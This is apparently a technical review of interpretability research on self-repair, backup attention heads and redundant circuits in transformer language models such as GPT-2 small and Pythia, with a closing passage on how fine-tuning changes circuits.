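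The other 133 heads, taken together, go from opposing the right answer to supporting it, and this shift is slightly larger than the gain from the backups. They include the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that both became less negative after the knockout, and that head 10.7 came to favour the right name. So part of the recovery comes from heads that suppress the right answer less.

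The first row shows that single ablations can badly understate how much heads contribute. The three name movers directly contribute about as much as the entire logit difference, yet removing each one alone lowers it by an average of only 0.10, for a total of 0.30.

Gong and colleagues tested separately whether a head's change of output matters, because direct contributions do not prove that it does. They removed the name movers and then froze chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not react. Freezing the eight backups caused a further drop of 0.57. Freezing the eight heads whose direct contribution to the answer rose most after the knockout caused a drop of 1.62. This second group repeatedly included the negative head 10.7, so it seems likely that this head's reaction accounts for a good part of the repair, although freezing eight heads together cannot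 isolate the effect of one.

### Proposed mechanisms of self-repair

Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair, and they have proposed several mechanisms for it.

The clearest explanation is for head 10.7. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) showed that this head attends to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. When the name movers are removed, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so 10.7 suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on a narrow task to this mechanism.

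Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe two more self-repair mechanisms in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. The first is LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the final unembedding. If removing a head shrinks the stream, this division magnifies everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. The second, which they call anti-erasure, involves a few neurons in late MLP blocks that normally cancel part of an earlier head's output. When that head is removed, the neurons cancel less, much as head 10.7 does. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

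Gong and colleagues tested how much LayerNorm contributes to the backup effect in GPT-2 small. They recorded the LayerNorm divisors in an intact run and reused them in the ablated runs, so that LayerNorm could not magnify the remaining signals. Removing the name movers still made the backups more important, and the increase was 81% as large as with normal LayerNorm. Rescaling therefore explains only a small part of how these eight heads respond, though it may explain more of the recovery elsewhere in the network.

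Whole layers can also compensate for each other. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed entire attention layers from Chinchilla 7B and found that a later attention layer often made up for the loss. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading candidate for the next token, and do so less after an attention layer is removed.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training and so could favour networks with spare components. They did not test this, and McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues also suggest that the heads may not be fully redundant. Training is unlikely to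 favour two perfectly redundant modules, but two heads that do different jobs on general text can easily look redundant on one narrow kind of sentence. The mixed behaviour of the eight backups fits this explanation well.

### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they happened to remove the name movers together. Gong and colleagues developed a systematic search for backups. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of known primary components, and the method searches for components whose ablation has a larger effect once $S$ is removed. This applies the conditional test from the two-path example to every other head in turn.

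Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_M$ the logits after ablating a set $M$. For a candidate head $u$, the effects of ablating it with and without the primary set in place are

$$\delta z_u=z_0-z_{\{u\}},\qquad \delta z_{u\mid S}=z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}.$$

Each effect is a list of changes, one per token in the vocabulary. To reduce a list $v$ to a single size, Gong and colleagues in effect take its variance, weighting each token $i$ by the probability $p_i$ that the intact model gives it, and average over prompts:

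$$\mathcal E(v)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2\Big],\qquad \bar v=\sum_i p_i v_i.$$

A shift that raises all logits equally has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score is then the growth in size,

$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal E(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal E(\delta z_u).$$

The subtraction gives a score of zero to any head that is equally important in both conditions. The method requires neither the right answer nor a gradient. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 forward passes per prompt in addition to the intact run, far fewer than testing every pair of heads would take.

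Gong and colleagues prove that the difference $\delta z_{u\mid S}-\delta z_u$ equals the sum of all interactions that link $u$ to members of $S$, including those among three or more heads. Testing $u$ against each name mover separately would miss these higher-order interactions and, in this case, take twice as many passes.

They also prove that scores from the intact model can fail in principle. Suppose the logits are

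$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is not, $a_b$ is the activation of a backup, and $w$ is the direction that favours the right answer. Add an irrelevant component with activation $a_n$ that does not appear in the formula at all. In the intact model both activations are 1. Since $q=1$, the term with $a_b$ vanishes, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to it is zero. The irrelevant component has exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, and any score that uses only these three quantities must rate the two equally. Remove the primary set and $q$ becomes 0. Ablating the backup now removes $w$, while ablating the other component still does nothing.

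The proof covers only those three quantities, measured for each component separately. Measurements that relate components to one another, or to particular words, can identify backup heads better without removing any components. Gong and colleagues found two that work well. One is how strongly the size of a head's output correlates with that of the name movers, which requires knowing which heads are the name movers. The other is how strongly a head attends to the indirect object, which requires knowing what the name movers do.

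### Recovering the eight backups

Gong and colleagues scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Primary heads removed? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method | No | 0.665 |
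| Size of effect after removal | Yes | 0.758 |
| Co-activation with name movers | No | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Compared with and without | 0.941 |
| Attention to the indirect object | No | 0.96 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing heads before and after removing the name movers. Measuring effects only after removal gives 0.758, because heads that were already important in the intact model still rank highly. Subtracting each head's gradient score in the intact model from its score after removal gives 0.938. This is almost as good as the full method, so a researcher who already has a gradient method can get nearly the same benefit by running it before and after removal.

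Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads, which a researcher would examine first, are documented backups. The benchmark also somewhat favours conditional methods, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. To avoid this bias, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set of five dormant heads from attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set and single ablation 0.444, so co-ablation's advantage does not depend on how Wang and colleagues chose their list.

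Removing other heads that do similar damage does not expose the backups, which are thus specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers on three measures: the damage done by removing them, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the network. With these sets removed, the method recovered the backups at an AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

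Because of this specificity, the researcher has to know the primary set reasonably well. One of the three name movers is enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowers it to 0.74.

Adding the recovered heads also improves the circuit. Gong and colleagues measured how differently the circuit and the whole model respond to losing the name movers, and called this difference incompleteness. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 with the eight top-ranked heads added, and 0.50 with eight random heads added. Adding the documented backups gave 0.30. However, lower incompleteness does not show that the added heads are the right ones. Choosing eight heads solely by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. The measure is also narrower than Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness,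 because it covers only one removal.

In a stricter test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight heads that conditional co-ablation chose, and compared the effect with that of removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the chosen ones. Gong and colleagues describe the match as close, but on this measure it is only modestly better than a random choice. The match in the full output distribution is more convincing, with a KL divergence of 0.17 for the chosen heads and 0.47 for random ones.

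### Other mechanisms and other models

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so the evidence beyond this task is indirect. Gong and colleagues tested four groups of heads (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads) on three prompt forms each. In each of the twelve cases, they removed the group, then froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it contributed to the repair. Their score agreed with this measure in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score therefore picks up some real repair, but the correlation is too weak to identify the heads responsible.

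They also tried eight models from other families, ranging from 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random heads. Gradient scores from the intact models worked about as well. The best of them averaged 6.9 times the random damage across families, compared with 6.7 for conditional co-ablation, so the method's large advantage over such scores in GPT-2 small did not carry over. One reason may be that the test counts any head whose removal does damage, including heads that mattered before the induction heads were removed.

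### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated primary component were already responding to it in the intact model, in the opposite direction, and that the ablation merely releases them. They therefore consider it mostly wrong to picture a "backup" as a part that waits until something fails.

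A full ablation cannot settle the matter because it gives only one point on a curve. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the intervention. They take two prompts that differ only in which answer is right, for example the same sentence with the two names exchanged. If $a$ and $a'$ are a component's activations on the two prompts, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta=a'-a$, they set the activation to

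$$a(\lambda)=m-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

At a dose of $\lambda=1$ the activation is untouched. At 0 it no longer distinguishes the two answers, and at −1 it has the value from the other prompt. At each dose they measure how much a later component $r$ supports the right answer, by giving it the value it would have on the other prompt under the matching dose and recording the loss. They claim that this contribution follows a straight line,

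$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is positive, the component passes the signal along, and they call it a relay. If the slope is negative, its contribution grows as the signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. A backup that switches on only after a serious loss would give a curve that stays flat and then rises.

Most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements true or false. Of the 81 units (neurons and other single directions in the weights) that the intervention could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The units were picked because their weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so these proportions are weak evidence about the networks as a whole. The fitted lines also predicted responses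 at held-out doses reasonably well, but those doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve with a quadratic term predicted the responses better. The results are better evidence of a smooth, roughly proportional response than of an exact law.

On the Mary and John task, Ahmad and colleagues varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and examined ten heads in the two layers above. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, seven times the next steepest. The response of 11.10, the second negative name mover, was curved at first but became linear once they also controlled 10.7, so 11.10 had apparently been reacting to 10.7.

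These results only partly match the original list of backups. Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 a backup, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in their eight. Of those eight, four follow the line, two (10.1 and 10.6) have slopes that cannot be distinguished from zero, and two are in the same layer as the name movers, so the intervention cannot affect them. The slopes of the four add up to −0.25, much smaller in magnitude than the slope of 10.7 alone. This agrees with the evidence from direct contributions that much of the repair comes from outside the eight.

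Results from Gong and colleagues support a proportional response. They reduced the output of the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much ablating a backup head hurt performance on average at each step. The effect rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, in almost equal increments and with no sign of a threshold.

A head can respond in proportion to the signal without opposing the right answer. Head 10.7 does oppose it in the intact model, but the eight backups together support it, with a direct contribution of +0.567. Head 10.0, one of the original name movers, also supports it, although Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the signal weakens. The silent backup in the earlier example also has a negative slope, since $b=w(s-a)$ falls linearly as $a$ rises, even though it contributes nothing in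 an intact run. The counterweight account therefore rules out a sudden switch for the heads that fit the line, but it is compatible with spare capacity that the intact model barely uses.

A head that ignores small changes in the name movers and reacts only when they are gone would count against this account. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out such a head. Head 10.6 may be one, because its slope is indistinguishable from zero, yet Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they removed all three name movers. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues left 10.0 in place and measured total effects. With different reference values, all ten of their heads, including 10.6, had slopes distinguishable from zero.

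The idea of a dose also exposes a problem for comparisons before and after fine-tuning, whichever account of the backups is right. Setting an activation to a fixed value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

which depends on the component's usual activations. Suppose that in the base model an activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on its partner. Setting it to zero on the first prompt gives $\lambda=-2$, which goes well past the partner's value. If fine-tuning shifts the two activations to 1 and −1, the same ablation gives $\lambda=0$ and just removes the signal. Average values are safer but not reliable on single prompts. In GPT-2 small, replacing 9.6 by its average gave a typical dose near 0, yet for 40% of the prompt pairs the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1. An ablation effect can therefore change after fine-tuning simply because the same procedure now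 removes a different amount of signal, even if every later head responds exactly as it did before. Choosing the replacement values separately in each model, so that the doses match, would remove this source of error.

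## Different subgraphs that perform the same task

Backup heads matter most when other heads are missing. Some researchers claim that models also contain a stronger kind of redundancy, in which several circuits that share hardly any edges perform the same task in parallel. Their evidence is that searches of one model on one task can return very different subgraphs. But this could also happen because many subgraphs describe a single mechanism equally well, or because the search is noisy and picks up edges that contribute little. Researchers studying fine-tuning need to distinguish these explanations, because noise and alternative descriptions can make circuits differ even when training has changed nothing.

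### A search that avoids its earlier answers

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that several mechanisms in a model can perform the same task. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small and a search method called DiscoGP, which looks for a subgraph that performs the task when every other edge is set to zero. They call such a subgraph a sheaf. This test is stricter than the usual faithfulness test, in which the excluded edges carry values from a corrupted prompt and so still supply much of the context.

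DiscoGP gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of keeping the edge. It then adjusts all these numbers together to minimise a sum of penalties. One penalises wrong answers by the subgraph, one penalises size, and one penalises subgraphs whose removal leaves the model still able to do the task. To find a second subgraph, Chen, Jin and colleagues add a charge for reusing edges from the set $R$ that an earlier search found:

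$$\frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily reuse counts against the other penalties.

On the Mary and John task, this procedure produced subgraph A, with 1,158 edges, and subgraph B, with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that occur in either. Without the overlap penalty, two searches with different random seeds produced subgraphs that shared 18.5% of their edges. On the other tasks, which involved grammar and Python code, the penalised pairs shared 5% to 11% of their edges and scored between 91% and 100%.

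By chance, A and B would have about $1158\times1289/32491\approx46$ edges in common. They share twice that many, even though the search was designed to avoid overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. A and B also share most of their components, since each contains around 70% of the graph's nodes, and 64.2% of the nodes in at least one of them are in both. So they differ mainly in how they connect many of the same heads and MLP blocks, and comparing only their components would make them look rather similar.

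Running the penalised search twenty times gave subgraphs that averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges were in all twenty subgraphs, while 7,382 were in at least one. With different seeds and no penalty, 20 edges were in every subgraph and 6,560 were in at least one. The subgraphs seem to share a small core, with a large remainder that varies between runs. Each penalised subgraph holds about 3% of the edges, and twenty random subgraphs of that size would be expected to have no edge in common. The 11 common edges alone also exceed 90% accuracy. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core, though in an appendix they allow that the common edges may be essentially indispensable and the extra ones noise.

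### Does the intact model use these subgraphs?

Chen, Jin and colleagues contrast their subgraphs with backup heads, which they regard as inactive until something fails. They think A and B are both active in the normal model, but the experiment shows only that each works when everything else is switched off. The optimiser had 32,491 switches to set and only had to get one name ranked above another, so it might well have found a subgraph that the intact model never relies on.

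The paper's own removal test casts doubt on whether A and B are independent mechanisms. Deleting A from the model lowers accuracy to 46.2%, slightly below chance, even though the model keeps 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges (93%). If B were a second working mechanism, one would expect the model to still perform the task. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or edges outside B interfere with it once A is removed. In both cases, A and B are not redundant in the sense of the two-path example, where each path can take over from the other. The search also encourages a shared bottleneck, because it rewards subgraphs whose removal ruins the task.

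Chen, Jin and colleagues searched within the 11 common edges and found three that achieve 86.7% accuracy on their own. These edges form a single path from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is unexpected in a circuit for naming Mary because it is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of "Mary" in the intact model.

The wiring suggests an explanation. The path feeds only the head's value input, which determines what the head writes. The inputs that determine where it attends are zero, so it attends to all positions equally. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logit of every name it attends to will lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. This is an inference from the wiring, not an experimental result. If it is correct, the subgraph usually gives the right answer by a method the full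 model doesn't use.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also cut the three edges in the intact model. Cutting any one lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but cutting any two lowers it to about 31%. Testing one edge at a time would therefore have missed all three. The size of the drop is surprising. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is cut, the head can affect the answer only through the few components after it, yet also cutting its input from the first MLP block reduces accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. This measurement is worth repeating before relying on it heavily.

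Chen, Jin and colleagues tried to show that even these three edges are dispensable by prohibiting them during the search. No search then exceeded 80% accuracy on the full task. They succeeded only after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. But in one half the right answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second, so a subgraph could score perfectly on either half by position alone, without identifying which name occurs twice. Success on the separate halves is therefore weak evidence that the full task can be performed without these edges.

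The scoring rule also affects how much the subgraphs differ. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the search with EdgePruning, the mask-learning method used in the work on OR gates. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when a subgraph only had to pick the right answer, and 34% when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They attribute the greater overlap to edges that serve the model's general output rather than the task, which may be right. The result also shows that a looser criterion admits more subgraphs, regardless of how many mechanisms the model has.

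### What the existence theorem takes for granted

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a theorem that low-overlap circuits exist. They assume that each edge $e$ makes an approximately additive contribution $J_e(x)$ to the logits on prompt $x$. They further assume two edge sets $E_A$ and $E_B$ with little overlap and nearly equal total contributions:

$$\max_x\Big\|\sum_{e\in E_A}J_e(x)-\sum_{e\in E_B}J_e(x)\Big\|_\infty\le\delta.$$

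Another assumption is that the full model's top token leads the next by a logit margin of at least $\gamma$, and that pruning changes no logit by more than $\delta<\gamma/2$. The top token's logit can then fall by at most $\delta$ and any other token's logit can rise by at most $\delta$, so the margin stays at least $\gamma-2\delta>0$. Both circuits therefore predict the same top token as the full model.

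The argument is valid, but its assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. One assumption is that there are two sets with little overlap, and another is that any pruned model under consideration gives the same answers as the full model. It remains to be shown that real transformers satisfy these assumptions.

The appendix gives a counting argument for the matching pair. If there are more edge sets than distinguishable outputs, two of the sets must produce nearly the same output. In the appendix's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has $12\times13=156$ removable edges and therefore fewer than $2^{156}$ edge sets of any given size. For $n$ prompts, the bound on the number of distinguishable outputs is at least $2^n$, so the argument cannot guarantee a match when there are more than 155 prompts. The finer graph used in the experiments has many more edge sets, so the argument could cover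 more prompts there. But even if two edge sets match, both could produce the wrong name, and only the assumption about pruning rules this out.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that seemed to specialise really did. They used a copying task in which the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. In each of four conditions, they drew all the words from a single frequency band, measured in the models' training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC on three independent samples per condition for each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

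| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rare-word circuit on common words | Common-word circuit on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 92.1% | 71.7% |

The last two columns give accuracy for the lower two bands ("rare") and the upper two ("common"). Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. The disagreement between searches within one band is much larger. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits for the same kind of prompt share well under half of their edges.

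The last two columns come from a transfer test, which runs a circuit found under one condition on prompts from another. Rare-word circuits did well on common words in all but the smallest model, although a circuit specialised for rare words should do badly on them. Common-word circuits transferred less well to rare words, which Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute to rare-word circuits having more edges. This asymmetry did not appear in subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not systematically larger.

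Bayat Makou and colleagues next looked at the edges that occurred in only one condition. These edges achieved 0% accuracy on their own. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy, and the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where ACDC had found them. That band's remaining advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and it was no longer significant when excluded edges carried average values instead of values from another prompt. So the edges help with copying in general, and they call this false appearance of specialisation "phantom specialization".

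These edges raised accuracy in the largest model by about 76 percentage points, although only 1% to 2% of them recurred in repeated searches. Random edges added almost nothing, so the gain is hard to explain if the unstable edges are just irrelevant ones added by noise. The model probably has many edges that can do similar work, and ACDC keeps an arbitrary selection of them, as it does with the senders of an OR gate. Bayat Makou and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which small differences in word frequency determine which edges are kept.

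Defining the common core as only the edges found in every circuit discards edges that the mechanism needs but that a given search may replace with an alternative. Edges found in all five conditions recovered only 13.7% to 71.4% of the full circuit's accuracy, and less in larger models. Adding edges found in most conditions raised this to at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This is another reason not to read much into the shrinking intersection of twenty subgraphs in GPT-2 small.

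Transfer tests can rule out specialisation, but they can't by themselves show that there is only one mechanism. In the two-path example, a circuit containing only A and another containing only B would each work on every prompt, even though the paths are separate. The large shared core is evidence for one mechanism here, as are interventions that swap internal representations between frequency bands without disrupting the task. All conditions also share 85% to 100% of the known copying circuit, which is built around induction heads.

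To check that their negative result wasn't due to an insensitive test, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The model either copies a word from the prompt or ignores the prompt and recalls a memorised association. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and their procedure then detected differences in both structure and function. The procedure can therefore detect a clear division of labour, but it might miss a subtle one. On the copying task, it could reliably detect an advantage for a circuit's own band only above a threshold of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. It also didn't test for specialisation by token position or by features inside a component.

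### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Specialisation, real or apparent, is harder to see when researchers test circuits too leniently. An edge-level evaluation sends clean activations only along the edges that the search selected. A source-level evaluation sends them along every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation could make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

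Subgraph A has only 3.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small but about 68% of the nodes. A source-level test would restore nearly every output of those nodes, and so test a large part of the model. Two circuits with different edges could then both score well because the test had added back most of what each left out. Many earlier studies define their circuits by heads or other components, so a high faithfulness score in those studies gives little evidence about the particular connections between the components.

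### Circuits that depend on the wording

The case for real differences between subgraphs is stronger when the wording of the prompt changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates the effect of rewording from the variation caused by drawing new prompts of the same kind, and traces some of the variation between draws to how EAP-IG scores edges.

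Let an activation take the values $a^0,a^1,\dots,a^K$ as the input moves in $K$ equal steps from corrupted to clean, and let $g^k$ be the gradient of the task measure with respect to that activation at step $k$. EAP-IG and the alternative that Wu and colleagues propose, CEAP, then give the scores

$$\text{EAP-IG: }\;\frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g^k,\qquad \text{CEAP: }\;\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

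EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves during some steps, while CEAP weights each gradient by the distance the activation moves.

EAP-IG can rank branches of a model in the wrong order. Suppose the output is the sum of two branches. In the first, the activation is $x^2$ and the branch squares it. In the second, the activation is $x$ and the branch multiplies it by 0.8. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the first branch adds 1 to the output and the second adds 0.8. With very small steps, EAP-IG scores the first branch at $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx=2/3$, below the second at 0.8. CEAP scores them correctly at 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such additive branches correctly and that EAP-IG does not. In experiments with four models and three tasks, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a larger pool and found that CEAP circuits overlapped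 across sets about as much as EAP-IG circuits or more. Part of the variation between searches therefore comes from the method rather than the model.

The effect of wording persisted with the better method. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from different templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M, and on the Mary and John task and a number-comparison task. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because there is no limit to the number of possible templates.

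Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from repeated searches within one band. Here, circuits differ far more between groups than within them, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Whether the groups are separate mechanisms is less certain. The overlap figures describe which edges score highly, and one mechanism could use different edges when the relevant words appear in different places. Running the circuits from one group on prompts from the other would help to decide. If they failed on those prompts, that would be stronger evidence for two mechanisms than low overlap is.

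### Testing every subset of fourteen heads

Most searches examine a tiny fraction of the possible circuits, so they can't establish whether another circuit would also have worked. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) avoided this problem by testing every subset of a small pool of heads. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name, so that "Mary" is right for one and "John" for the other. For each set $S$ of heads, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last word of the first prompt with those from the second, and recorded whether the model switched to the second prompt's answer. The success rate $\mu_S$ measures how well those heads carry the answer. The rest of the model keeps running normally, so a set can't succeed merely because it works in isolation.

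For each model, the experiment tested all $2^{14}=16{,}384$ subsets of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects, using 2,048 prompt pairs. In GPT-2 small, the smallest subset that succeeds more than 90% of the time consists of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. All three are S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name. The best pair of heads succeeds only 46.6% of the time. In each model, the smallest sufficient set is the only sufficient set of its size among the 14 heads.

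The unique smallest set of heads found by He and colleagues doesn't rule out redundancy elsewhere in the model. They look for the fewest heads that can redirect an otherwise intact model, and they intervene at a single position. Chen, Jin and colleagues allow about a thousand edges and test whether the subgraph can work alone. Larger sets leave more room for alternatives, so whether a circuit is unique depends partly on what it is required to do.

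He and colleagues repeated the test on five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differ only in their training seed. All scored between 98.9% and 99.8% on the task. Each needed two heads, and He and colleagues tested every pair and found that in each model, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs was sufficient. Networks with the same behaviour therefore do differ internally, at least when GPT-2 small is compared with the other five. Head numbers mean little across separately trained models, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and so keeps the numbering, which makes comparing heads more meaningful.

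The number of heads needed depends on the threshold as well as on the model. GPT-2 small's three heads succeed 90.5% of the time, which narrowly meets the threshold. At a threshold of 95%, GPT-2 small needs four heads, while three of the five seed models still need two and the others need three. He and colleagues followed one of these models through the last 250,000 of its 400,000 training steps. At the 95% threshold, its circuit went from two heads to three and back to two, while its accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A researcher who compared two of these checkpoints could report that the circuit had grown or shrunk when the success rate of its best pair of heads had merely crossed the threshold.

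Measurement error adds to the problem. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, testing every candidate on the same 100 prompts led to a false claim of success 38% of the time. Testing on 2,000 prompts still led to one 16% of the time. This happens because the researcher tests many sets and reports the one with the highest score, which is likely to have scored well partly by chance.

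### What this means for fine-tuning

A difference between the circuits of two models means little unless it exceeds the difference between circuits found by repeated searches of one model. Two searches of an unchanged Pythia-1.4b on the same kind of prompt find circuits that share only 38.5% of their edges on average. If a researcher searched the model once before fine-tuning and once after, and the circuits shared 37% of their edges, that overlap would be little evidence of rewiring. The baseline also depends on the method and the task. For DiscoGP on GPT-2 small, two random seeds give an overlap of 18.5% with no training in between.

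Comparing the circuits of a base model and a fine-tuned model also requires matching prompts. Developers often fine-tune chat models on a format with markers for the user and the assistant. If a researcher gives the base model plain text and the fine-tuned model the chat format, the circuits may differ because of the format alone, possibly by more than training would change them.

Even a difference that clearly exceeds the baseline may not reflect a change in mechanism. The circuits for different frequency bands had small but reliable differences in structure, yet the transfer tests found no matching difference in function. Fine-tuning could likewise lead the search to select different edges that perform the same function. High overlap doesn't show that nothing changed either, because a circuit shows only which edges matter, not what passes along them. Training may alter the weights inside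 a head without changing any of the circuit's edges.

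## Circuits compared before and after fine-tuning

Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning does to circuits. Two studies conclude that it strengthens a circuit the base model already had. A third concludes that it keeps most of the circuit's components but changes many of the connections between them. Redundancy could distort all three comparisons, and the first two contain signs that fine-tuning itself made the models more redundant.

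### More training on the Mary and John task

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task itself. They trained it on 6,360 sentences generated from fifteen templates, for between 1 and 100 epochs (passes through the data). At seven points they searched for the circuit again, largely by hand, using the same path patching and knockouts as the original study by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. Five of the seven points are shown here, with values in logits.

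| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Lead over the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

GPT-2 small already preferred the right name in more than 99% of sentences before training, so training could hardly improve its accuracy, but it did make the model more confident. The logit difference rose from 3.56, which puts the odds of "Mary" against "John" at about 35 to 1, to 26.83, which puts them at hundreds of billions to one. Chhabra and colleagues measured this on sentences from the fine-tuning set, so some of the later gain may be memorisation.

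They call the change circuit amplification, meaning that the circuit gets stronger without acquiring a new kind of mechanism. Heads in the original circuit perform their existing functions more strongly. Name mover 9.9, for instance, pays less attention to "John" and writes "Mary" more strongly. Other heads join the circuit and duplicate those functions, and some backup heads turn into name movers. The direct contribution of backup 10.10 rose from 0.4 to 1.8 within three epochs. The negative name movers also grew stronger, although they work against the answer that training rewards.

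To estimate what the new heads contribute, Chhabra and colleagues ran the original circuit inside the fine-tuned model and compared it with the new one. The gap between them, shown in the last column of the table, is 19% of the new circuit's logit difference after one epoch but only 1.5% after a hundred, even though the circuit grew by about 40% in between. The later additions may contribute little, or the old heads may compensate when the new ones are removed. Removing the original name movers before testing the new heads would distinguish between these explanations.

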